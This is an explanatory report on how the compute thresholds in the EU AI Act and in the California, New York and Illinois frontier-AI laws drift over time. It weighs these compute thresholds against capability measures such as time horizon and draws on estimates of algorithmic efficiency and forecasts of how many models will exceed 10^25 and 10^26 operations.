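# Compute thresholds and capability thresholds for AI, and how each drifts over time

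## What an AI threshold measures and how it can go wrong

An AI threshold is a number that determines which AI models bring extra legal duties for their developers. The European Union and three US states have enacted such thresholds since 2024, and all four use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The laws concern general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Depending on the place, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish safety information, report serious incidents or submit to outside audits. Few or none of these duties apply to developers of models below the threshold.

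A well-known weakness of compute thresholds is that training methods improve, so developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations than before. A model may then stay under a fixed threshold while matching the models that legislators had in mind when they wrote it. An alternative is to set the threshold by what a system can do in tests, for example the length of task it can complete. Such a threshold would not depend on training methods, but it might cover a growing share of ordinary commercial software as AI improves. Comparing the two requires a clear idea of what it means for a threshold to be in the wrong place.

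### The parts of a threshold

A speed limit has the same structure as an AI threshold. Legislators want to prevent dangerous driving, but roadside devices can measure speed and not danger, so legislators set a speed limit, say 50 km/h in towns, and a fine for exceeding it. Dangerous driving is the target, the property the rule is meant to catch. Speed is the proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The line is 50 km/h, the value of the proxy above which the consequence, a fine, applies.

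In AI law, the proxy is less directly connected to its target. Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the state's compute threshold as a proxy for a model's sophistication and, through that, for its risk. Either connection can fail, because a developer can use a great deal of compute on a mediocre model, and a very capable model may be of little use for weapons or hacking.

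An error does more harm when the consequence is more severe. Wrongly taking away a careful driver's licence, for example, harms her more than wrongly fining her. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend using it as an initial filter to identify models that regulators should look at more closely. Further tests of those models should then determine which safety measures their developers have to take.

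### Under-inclusion, over-inclusion and drift

*Playing by the Rules* (1991), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, gives the standard account of how such rules go wrong. In one example, a restaurant owner who wants customers to eat in peace bans dogs after one annoys them. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would have lain quietly under the table, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about a customer who shouts into his phone.

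Schauer held that better drafting cannot remove these errors altogether. A rule relies on a feature that usually accompanies what its makers care about, so there will be exceptions. An official who sets the rule aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose is judging each case on its merits rather than applying a rule. Case-by-case judgement is slower and less predictable, and it requires more trust in the official. Rule-makers accept some wrong results to avoid these drawbacks.

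California's *SB 53* (2025) requires the state's technology department, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on these criteria. As Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the companies that supply the computers can check the figure.

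An AI threshold is under-inclusive when a system has the target property but its proxy value does not exceed the threshold, and over-inclusive when a system lacks the property but its proxy value exceeds the threshold. Both errors come in degrees. Suppose 8 of the 20 models on the market are dangerous, and a threshold covers 10 models, 6 of them dangerous. The threshold misses 2 of the 8 dangerous models, an under-inclusion of 25%. Of the 10 models it covers, 4 are harmless, an over-inclusion of 40%.

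*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion harms the public because it leaves risky systems outside the rules legislators wrote for them. Lowering a threshold usually reduces under-inclusion but increases over-inclusion, and raising it does the reverse.

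Drift is a change in these errors over time while the threshold stays the same. A town that set a 50 km/h speed limit in 1960 set it for cars with weak brakes. A driver going 55 in a modern car may be safe, so the limit now prohibits more harmless driving than it did. A driver reading her phone at 40 is a danger nobody in 1960 had in mind, and she is within the limit. Both errors have grown because speed has become a less reliable measure of danger. AI thresholds could drift too. Within weeks of SB 53's enactment, law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" as more models crossed the threshold.

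### Training compute and time horizon

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and it is easily confused with a computer's speed. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus during a calculation. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic on numbers with decimals. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs fall short of a chip's top speed, but newer chips are faster.

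Which training compute counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data and then adjust it, for example by fine-tuning it on narrower material or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial run, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added around 1% more compute and other companies often fine-tune the same model again. California, New York and Illinois count the later stages as well, and a recital of the EU AI Act also includes them.

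Time horizon measures performance instead. It is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and estimates it from trials on tasks of many lengths. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a competent professional two hours. The system itself may take minutes or many hours, since the human's time is used only to gauge difficulty. A stricter success rate, such as 80%, gives a shorter horizon for the same system. The doubling time is how long the best measured horizon takes to double.

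A developer also knows roughly how much compute a model will use before building it, but can test the model's capabilities only once it exists. Heim and Koessler preferred compute for the initial filter largely for this reason, although they considered capabilities a better proxy for risk.

### The compute lines now in law

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the order contained two complementary definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The first covered large, broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The second set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it had to notify the government of their training runs and share the results of red-teaming, in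 which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The Center for Data Innovation, which sees no strong technical basis for the threshold, said no model on the market had yet crossed it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators took up the figure.

| Law | Compute line | Standing in late 2026 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 | Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
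| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Transparency reports, published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Similar to New York, plus annual independent audits |

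Under the European Union's *AI Act*, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The state laws are closer to a plain speed limit. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 as the final version of the RAISE Act, uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. So does the Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms. All three states place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

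Congress has not enacted a counterpart. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) lists two bills from July 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. As of the autumn, none of the bipartisan proposals for mandatory rules had become law, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would adopt the 10^26 definition nationwide. By contrast, President Trump's executive order on voluntary oversight of frontier models contains no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

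None of the four statutes uses time horizon to decide which models it covers, and no bill appears to propose doing so. The EU AI Act comes closest, since it lets officials classify a model by "indicators and benchmarks" of its capabilities, which could include time horizon. The state laws use compute alone to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model, but they also require large developers to define their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Those thresholds affect how a developer handles a model that the law already covers.

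### A fixed level of danger, or nearness to the frontier

A compute threshold can serve two targets, and SB 53 contains both. One is a fixed level of danger. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of several ways, including expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's control. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

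Whether a model counts as dangerous under the law does not depend on how it compares with its rivals. The law excludes information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. A system that helps to build a weapon therefore still counts as dangerous even if better systems would help too.

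The other target is nearness to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. The California Legislature's findings describe tracking "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The yearly review has the same aim. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. This target is sensible because new abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models, before anyone knows which dangers to test for, and because the companies that build those models can usually afford to comply.

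As long as only the most advanced models are dangerous, a legislature need not choose between targeting the most advanced models and targeting dangerous ones. But the California Legislature acknowledged in another finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

Suppose that in 2025 a company trains a hypothetical model, Heron, with 2 × 10^26 operations. Heron is among the best models in the world and can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations correctly covers it, whether the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities or the most advanced models. By 2028, thirty other models outperform Heron, though its developer still sells it. A second company then uses newer methods to train Heron-B, which has exactly the same abilities, with only 5 × 10^25 operations,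 which is below the threshold.

| Model in 2028 | Covered by a line at 10^26? | If the target is a fixed level of danger | If the target is nearness to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron (2 × 10^26) | Yes | Correct | Over-inclusion |
| Heron-B (5 × 10^25) | No | Under-inclusion | Correct |

A user could not tell Heron and Heron-B apart. A legislature concerned with danger would find the line too high because it does not cover Heron-B, while one concerned with the frontier would find it too low because it still covers Heron. Lowering the line to 4 × 10^25 would bring Heron-B, a second outdated model, under a law meant for the most advanced ones. Raising it to 10^27 would release Heron and leave two dangerous models without oversight. Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that the direction in which a compute line should move over time "is not obvious". It cannot be obvious for a statute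 that targets both danger and the frontier, because the two aims require moving the line in opposite directions.

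## How a fixed compute line comes to miss capable models

Heron-B matched Heron three years later with a quarter of the training compute. Published estimates suggest that training efficiency improves faster than in this example. If it triples each year, a developer in 2028 would need only one twenty-seventh of the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train Heron in 2025, or about 7 × 10^24. That is below the European line as well as the American ones.

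### Why the same capability needs less compute each year

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes computing operations, and a bigger model or more data usually gives a better result but requires more of them. Researchers call this regular relation between compute and performance a scaling law.

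Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. After 2017, developers of language models switched from a design called the LSTM to one called the Transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both designs and found that the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach one modest standard of text prediction. Developers have since found a better balance between model size and the amount of data, cleaned up the data, and built "mixture of experts" models, in which only some of the parameters are active at any moment.

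Such gains multiply. An improvement that halves the compute for some capability brings 10^26 operations down to 5 × 10^25, and another of the same size halves what remains. Researchers therefore describe the growth of algorithmic efficiency by a yearly factor, g. If a capability needs C0 operations at the start, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Suppose a capability needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order introduced that figure. If g is 3, the requirement falls by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 by October 2026, to about 3.7 × 10^24. If g is 6, it falls by a factor of 216, to about 4.6 × 10^23. At either rate, a new model with that capability could stay below every compute line now in law.

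Effective compute expresses the same gain by multiplying actual compute by the improvement in efficiency since some reference point. Heron-B used 5 × 10^25 operations with methods four times as efficient as Heron's, so its effective compute is 2 × 10^26, the same as Heron's. A line on effective compute would cover both models. In 2024, however, Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using such a line because researchers had not agreed which test should anchor the measure, nobody can calculate it reliably before the model exists, and outsiders may need to see the developer's trade secrets to check it. They thought it better suited to companies' internal use.

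### Estimates of the yearly factor

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a similar guess of about 4, made in 2025 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

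The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A later calculation with updated data gave the 2024 estimate a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. The estimate also depends on the assumption that all developers use equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly distort the result. Anson Ho, the lead author, calls the objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

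*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of the older data: tests of AI models become too easy within a year or two, so no single test can compare models released far apart. The paper combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests, and places each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability score equals a test's difficulty should get half the marks on that test. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

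Converting scores into efficiency required an estimate of what extra compute achieves by itself. Meta's Llama models made this possible because Meta had trained several sizes with the same methods and data. Across three Llama families, ten times more compute raised the score by about 0.39 on average. The leading models improved by about 0.30 a year beyond what their additional compute could explain. A year of better methods therefore raised scores about as much as a sixfold increase in compute (0.30/0.39 ≈ 0.77, and 10^0.77 ≈ 6).

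The conversion depends on only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a yearly factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much, and they trusted it less, but they saw no strong reason to leave it out.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

These estimates are mostly attempts to isolate frontier progress, which is how much more capability leading developers get from a given amount of compute by using better methods. Frontier progress is hard to observe because nobody in 2012 trained a model of today's size with the methods of 2012. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a developer has already reached. Release dates, test scores and compute estimates are enough to measure it.

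Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know that the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of the leader's model. However, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies may keep their innovations from spreading, which would slow followers down but not stop them, as long as the field shares some of its progress.

In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured the catch-up rate using Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of a series of score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached the level with less compute than any before them. At the median level, the compute required fell 16-fold per year. An average that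 gave more weight to levels with more models showed a fall of nearly 60-fold per year.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came seven and a half months later and outperformed the first with about a tenth of the training compute, close to what a 60-fold rate implies. But rates at individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which a commenter on the post took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that the result depended on two models with unusually high compute for their ability, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the second objection.

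The estimates are also uncertain because newer models may have been trained more for the tests, and many rely partly on extra compute used while answering, which a training count does not include. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The critic and Scher still made similar forecasts for the year after September 2025. The critic expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold, and Scher expected it to fall about 20-fold.

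| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor g | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training run, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 | 25 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 | Sensitive to the extrapolation | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 | 15 months |
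| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 | 12 months |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2–200 | 7 to 10 months |

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about three years.

The fastest rates are unreliable over periods that long. After three years at 60-fold a year, one Nvidia A100 chip running at top speed could reproduce our October 2023 capability in under three weeks. Scher's data don't support so extreme a result. For several of the score levels behind the estimate, the models span only seven to nine months, and rapid catching up over that time may not continue.

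### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also treats g as the same for small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against this. The Transformer's eightfold advantage over the LSTM grew to 29-fold when they required more accurate text prediction, which takes more compute. Most other changes they tested, such as newer ways of keeping training stable, gave the same small benefit at every size.

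In one study, all the improvements that researchers could test or find in the literature combined to less than a 100-fold gain at the smallest scales, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, raised the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this closed most of the gap, and the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the total.

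If the same pattern holds at 10^25 operations, new methods help a well-funded company just below a compute line far more than they help a university laboratory with a thousandth of its budget. Large companies would then produce capable models below the line before small companies did. The measured rate of progress would also depend on the starting point. The same series of modern models improves by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer, which they beat by a constant factor of two. A rapid fall in the past therefore does not guarantee that the compute needed for today's capabilities will fall as fast.

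Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances historically needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. If so, the compute line would also drift more slowly if training runs stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the dependence on scale but suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large models because they were building ever larger models. Had compute stayed flat, they might have looked for methods that work well at small scale, and the line would have drifted anyway.

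The experiments cannot settle this. Epoch AI notes that they extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude, and they did not test better data. Anson Ho thinks better data may explain much of the recent progress. That would fit the past year, when capabilities rose though training compute grew little.

### Capability that a training count leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable without adding much to the compute that the law counts. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. The small model's total normally leaves out the compute used to train the large one. The recital in the EU AI Act mentions generating synthetic data among the activities to count, but not training the model that generates it.

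Researchers disagree about whether estimates of efficiency should include distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to know what the final training run achieves by itself. Scher objects that developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can, so an estimate of catch-up should include the effect. Scher's view is the relevant one for a compute line, because a dangerous model is no safer when its developer used a larger model to train it. But distillation mainly spreads capabilities that a larger model already has, so it does little to advance the frontier.

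Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run, can also make a model more capable than one would expect from its compute total. Heim and Koessler report that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 1% more on fine-tuning. An American regulator who counts both stages gets 2.02 × 10^25, although the model may perform like one with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. Counting the later stages, as the state laws do, therefore does little to correct the mismatch when those stages use little compute. It matters more for a model such as Grok 4, which xAI trained with a great deal of post-training compute.

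Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set a compute threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements of this kind. They did not expect post-training to make a model more capable than several generations of larger ones. Soon afterwards, developers introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute.

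Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use. Letting a model work longer improves its answers without changing its training compute, so a threshold based on training compute doesn't capture the improvement. A commenter on Scher's post noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Intelligence Index with extended reasoning and 41 without it.

How much this matters depends on the cost of running the model. Scher considers that cost a minor obstacle to misuse, citing a study in which an AI system produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic in the comments replied that cost still matters for harder tasks at the limit of what models can do. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that if reaching dangerous performance takes a lot of compute at the time of use, it may be possible only in large data centres, which governments can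 monitor.

### Models below the lines

The European presumption, set at 10^25 operations of training compute, would have covered GPT-4 but does not cover DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which clearly outperforms it and which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute above 10^25 operations, while Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's at 3.8 × 10^24, well under half the threshold. On the version of the Intelligence Index that Scher used, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 and GPT-4 scored 21.5. The index exaggerates the gap because it includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers trained their models to do in 2023.

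The American line is harder to test, because when the executive order set it, nobody had seen what a model above it could do. Ho and colleagues' scale allows a rough guess. GPT-4 scored 1.60 with more than 10^25 operations, so reaching 10^26 with its methods would have taken less than ten times as much compute and raised the score to about 2.0 at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22 on that scale, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores higher than Claude on the Intelligence Index, 66 to 50. DeepSeek therefore appears to have passed what a 10^26 model could have done with GPT-4's methods, using one twenty-sixth of that compute. This comparison joins two scales built from different tests, and a general score is a poor measure of any particular danger.

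Even leading developers do not always use more compute for each new model. A separate Epoch AI analysis concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it scores higher (2.65 versus 2.09). According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 also roughly matched Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the compute. Better methods may not explain the whole difference, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to determine whether its models fall above or below 10^26.

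Some models that worry researchers were below the line from the beginning, so drift does not explain why it misses them. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU should apply its strictest duties to ESM3, a protein-design model that could help with biological weapons. ESM3's training compute is below the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's guidelines appear to exclude it anyway because it does not generate human language.

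### Whether the line must fall as fast as efficiency rises

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the thresholds' role as a first filter. They also argued that a developer who evades a threshold by cutting compute ends up with a less capable model, given the methods available at the time. Later developers can stay below the threshold without losing capability only because methods gradually improve.

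They argue mainly that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a line must fall. Lowering the line at g, the rate of those gains, would keep it at the same capability. But that capability may become less dangerous, for instance if society adapts or if AI helps defenders more than attackers, and then the line could fall more slowly, stay fixed or even rise.

The argument that the compute line should fall no faster than efficiency rises is a good answer to anyone who would lower it mechanically each year, but that limit is less firm than it sounds. Heim and Koessler say that malicious actors may become more numerous or more willing to use AI. If so, a capability that was tolerable in 2023 would later be too dangerous, and the line would have to fall faster than efficiency rises. Their definition of efficiency also covers only better architectures and training algorithms. Distillation,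 post-training and longer reasoning make models below the line more capable too, so a regulator who set the limit at threefold a year, based only on a study of main training runs, would probably set it too low.

Hooker's warning on this point has held up better than her broader doubt. A regulator can still learn something about a model from its training compute, since more compute gives a better result with any given method. But the results possible with a fixed number of operations have changed a great deal in three years.

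### Which target loses coverage

Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that a gain in efficiency lets followers reach existing capabilities with less compute, but that leaders stay ahead by applying the same gain to their larger compute budgets. Suppose two developers each train with 10^25 operations and continue to share the same methods. One increases its compute fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler report for large training runs, and the other stays at 10^25. After three years the first has 64 times as much effective compute as the second, whatever the value of g, because efficiency gains multiply both developers' compute equally.

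Gains in efficiency therefore do little to weaken a law aimed at the most advanced models, provided that the largest training runs keep growing, because models below a fixed line then usually fall further behind the frontier. GPT-5 suggests that this growth can stall for a time. If leading companies shift their spending from training to longer reasoning, one of the best models in the world could be trained with less than 10^26 operations, and California's definition would not cover it. The European line is ten times lower, so it would still cover such a model unless its training compute fell below 10^25.

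A law aimed at a fixed level of danger has no such protection, since a follower's model is no less dangerous when the leader pulls ahead. Once a dangerous capability takes less training compute than the line, the law misses more models as more developers reach that capability with current methods. Barnett concludes that governments must then lower the line. He adds that limits on training compute would probably be unworkable at any level if a single consumer graphics chip became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

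## How the same compute line comes to cover more models

Better methods let Heron-B's developer stay below the compute line. Over the same years, other developers will cross it because they have more money for training and each dollar buys more computation. A line that covered two or three models when a legislature adopted it could later cover hundreds, most of them far behind the leading models.

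### Larger budgets and cheaper computation

Developers have scaled up their largest training runs mainly by spending more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) splits the growth into three factors. If past trends continue, each year the hardware for the largest run costs about three times as much, a dollar of hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much computation, and the run lasts about 13% longer. Together, these factors multiply the largest run's compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the 4.6 in Epoch AI's median scenario. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year.

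Chips alone have improved somewhat faster than the 1.3 figure, which also counts servers and networking. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, and it delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

In mid-2023, a developer doing a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations would have needed about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, worth roughly $1 billion with servers and networking. If computation per dollar improves by 30% a year, the hardware for the same run will cost about $280 million in 2028. If it improves by 49% a year, the hardware will cost about $140 million. The run itself costs less than the hardware, because the developer can use the hardware for other work afterwards.

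Neither cause changes what the run produces. With the same methods and data, 10^26 operations produce an equally capable model whether the hardware cost a billion dollars or a tenth of that. Heim and Koessler therefore question the EU AI Act's inclusion of "increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that may justify amending the compute line. If the phrase refers to cheaper computation, they argue, it may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation lets more developers reach the line but doesn't change how risky a model at the line is.

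Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the growth in the number of developers who can train a model to a given performance the "access effect". Cheaper chips and better methods both contribute to it, but they move models in opposite directions relative to a compute line. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips roughly doubled their performance per dollar every two years in that period, which explains a fourfold fall in cost. The remaining fiftyfold fall came largely from methods that need fewer operations. A developer who spends the same budget on cheaper chips can train with four times the compute and may cross the line, while one who uses better methods to match an existing model needs less compute and moves further below it.

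### Forecasts for the European and American lines

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They took Epoch AI's data on notable models, built scenarios for how future releases would be distributed by compute, and counted the models above each line. They also tested the method on 2020 to 2023, for which the true counts were known. That is a limited test for the legal lines, because GPT-4, the first model above 10^25, came out in March 2023 and no known model passed 10^26 until 2025.

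The European forecast could be met even if releases continued at their 2024 pace. Developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 operations that year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and Epoch AI had identified 33 in all by mid-2025. At two a month, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the line within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

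For the American line, Epoch AI projected about 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Interpolating between the last two figures gives roughly 140 to 160 at the end of 2028, around the top of Kumar and Manning's range. This agreement is weak confirmation because both forecasts use the same data. In Epoch AI's other scenarios, the total for 2030 is 61 if investment levels off once developers have finished the computing clusters already under construction in 2025, and 528 if investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for a cluster costing about $1 trillion.

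### The known models above 10^26

Far fewer models are publicly known to be above the American line than the median projection. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has two, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative. Epoch AI thought the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the line. Grok 4 came out soon afterwards, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by then.

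Secrecy may explain part of the gap. Leading developers now publish few details of their training, so Epoch AI has to infer the compute of many models from their test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI lists at 6.4 × 10^25, above the American line.

Companies may also have chosen to use their compute differently. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes developers using a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, which gave developers little reason to change course.

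In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation cited Epoch AI's projection as evidence that a line meant for a handful of systems was on course to cover a couple of hundred. It may still do so, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and many more developers could soon afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But if they use the chips for experiments and for answering users instead, the projection is little help in predicting when the line will cover that many systems.

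The totals also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts separate training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted every released variant would get a higher number. The projections include only notable models, such as those that set a record on a recognised test or have many users. Nearly every model close to the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones do not. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 operations and considered only 156 of them notable. If the largest training runs come to use far more than 10^26 operations, the projections will leave out more of the models above that line.

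The mid-2025 list is also incomplete. It contains only models that developers have announced, and it leaves out 22 that might be above 10^25 operations because Epoch AI was not confident that they were.

### Which of the extra models are errors

Kumar and Manning also counted models above lines that move with the largest training run. In their median forecast, a line at one tenth of the largest run's compute would cover about 15 new models a year. A line closer to the largest run would cover about 7, and one further below it would cover 21 or 22. These numbers stay roughly stable from year to year, while the number of models above a fixed line keeps rising.

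Training compute is distributed across models in a fairly regular pattern, with a few models near the largest and many much smaller. Epoch AI found no clear trend in the shape of this distribution since 2010. As the largest run grows, the whole distribution shifts upward and more models exceed a fixed compute line, but the number within a given factor of the largest run changes little. This regularity is only approximate, and Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

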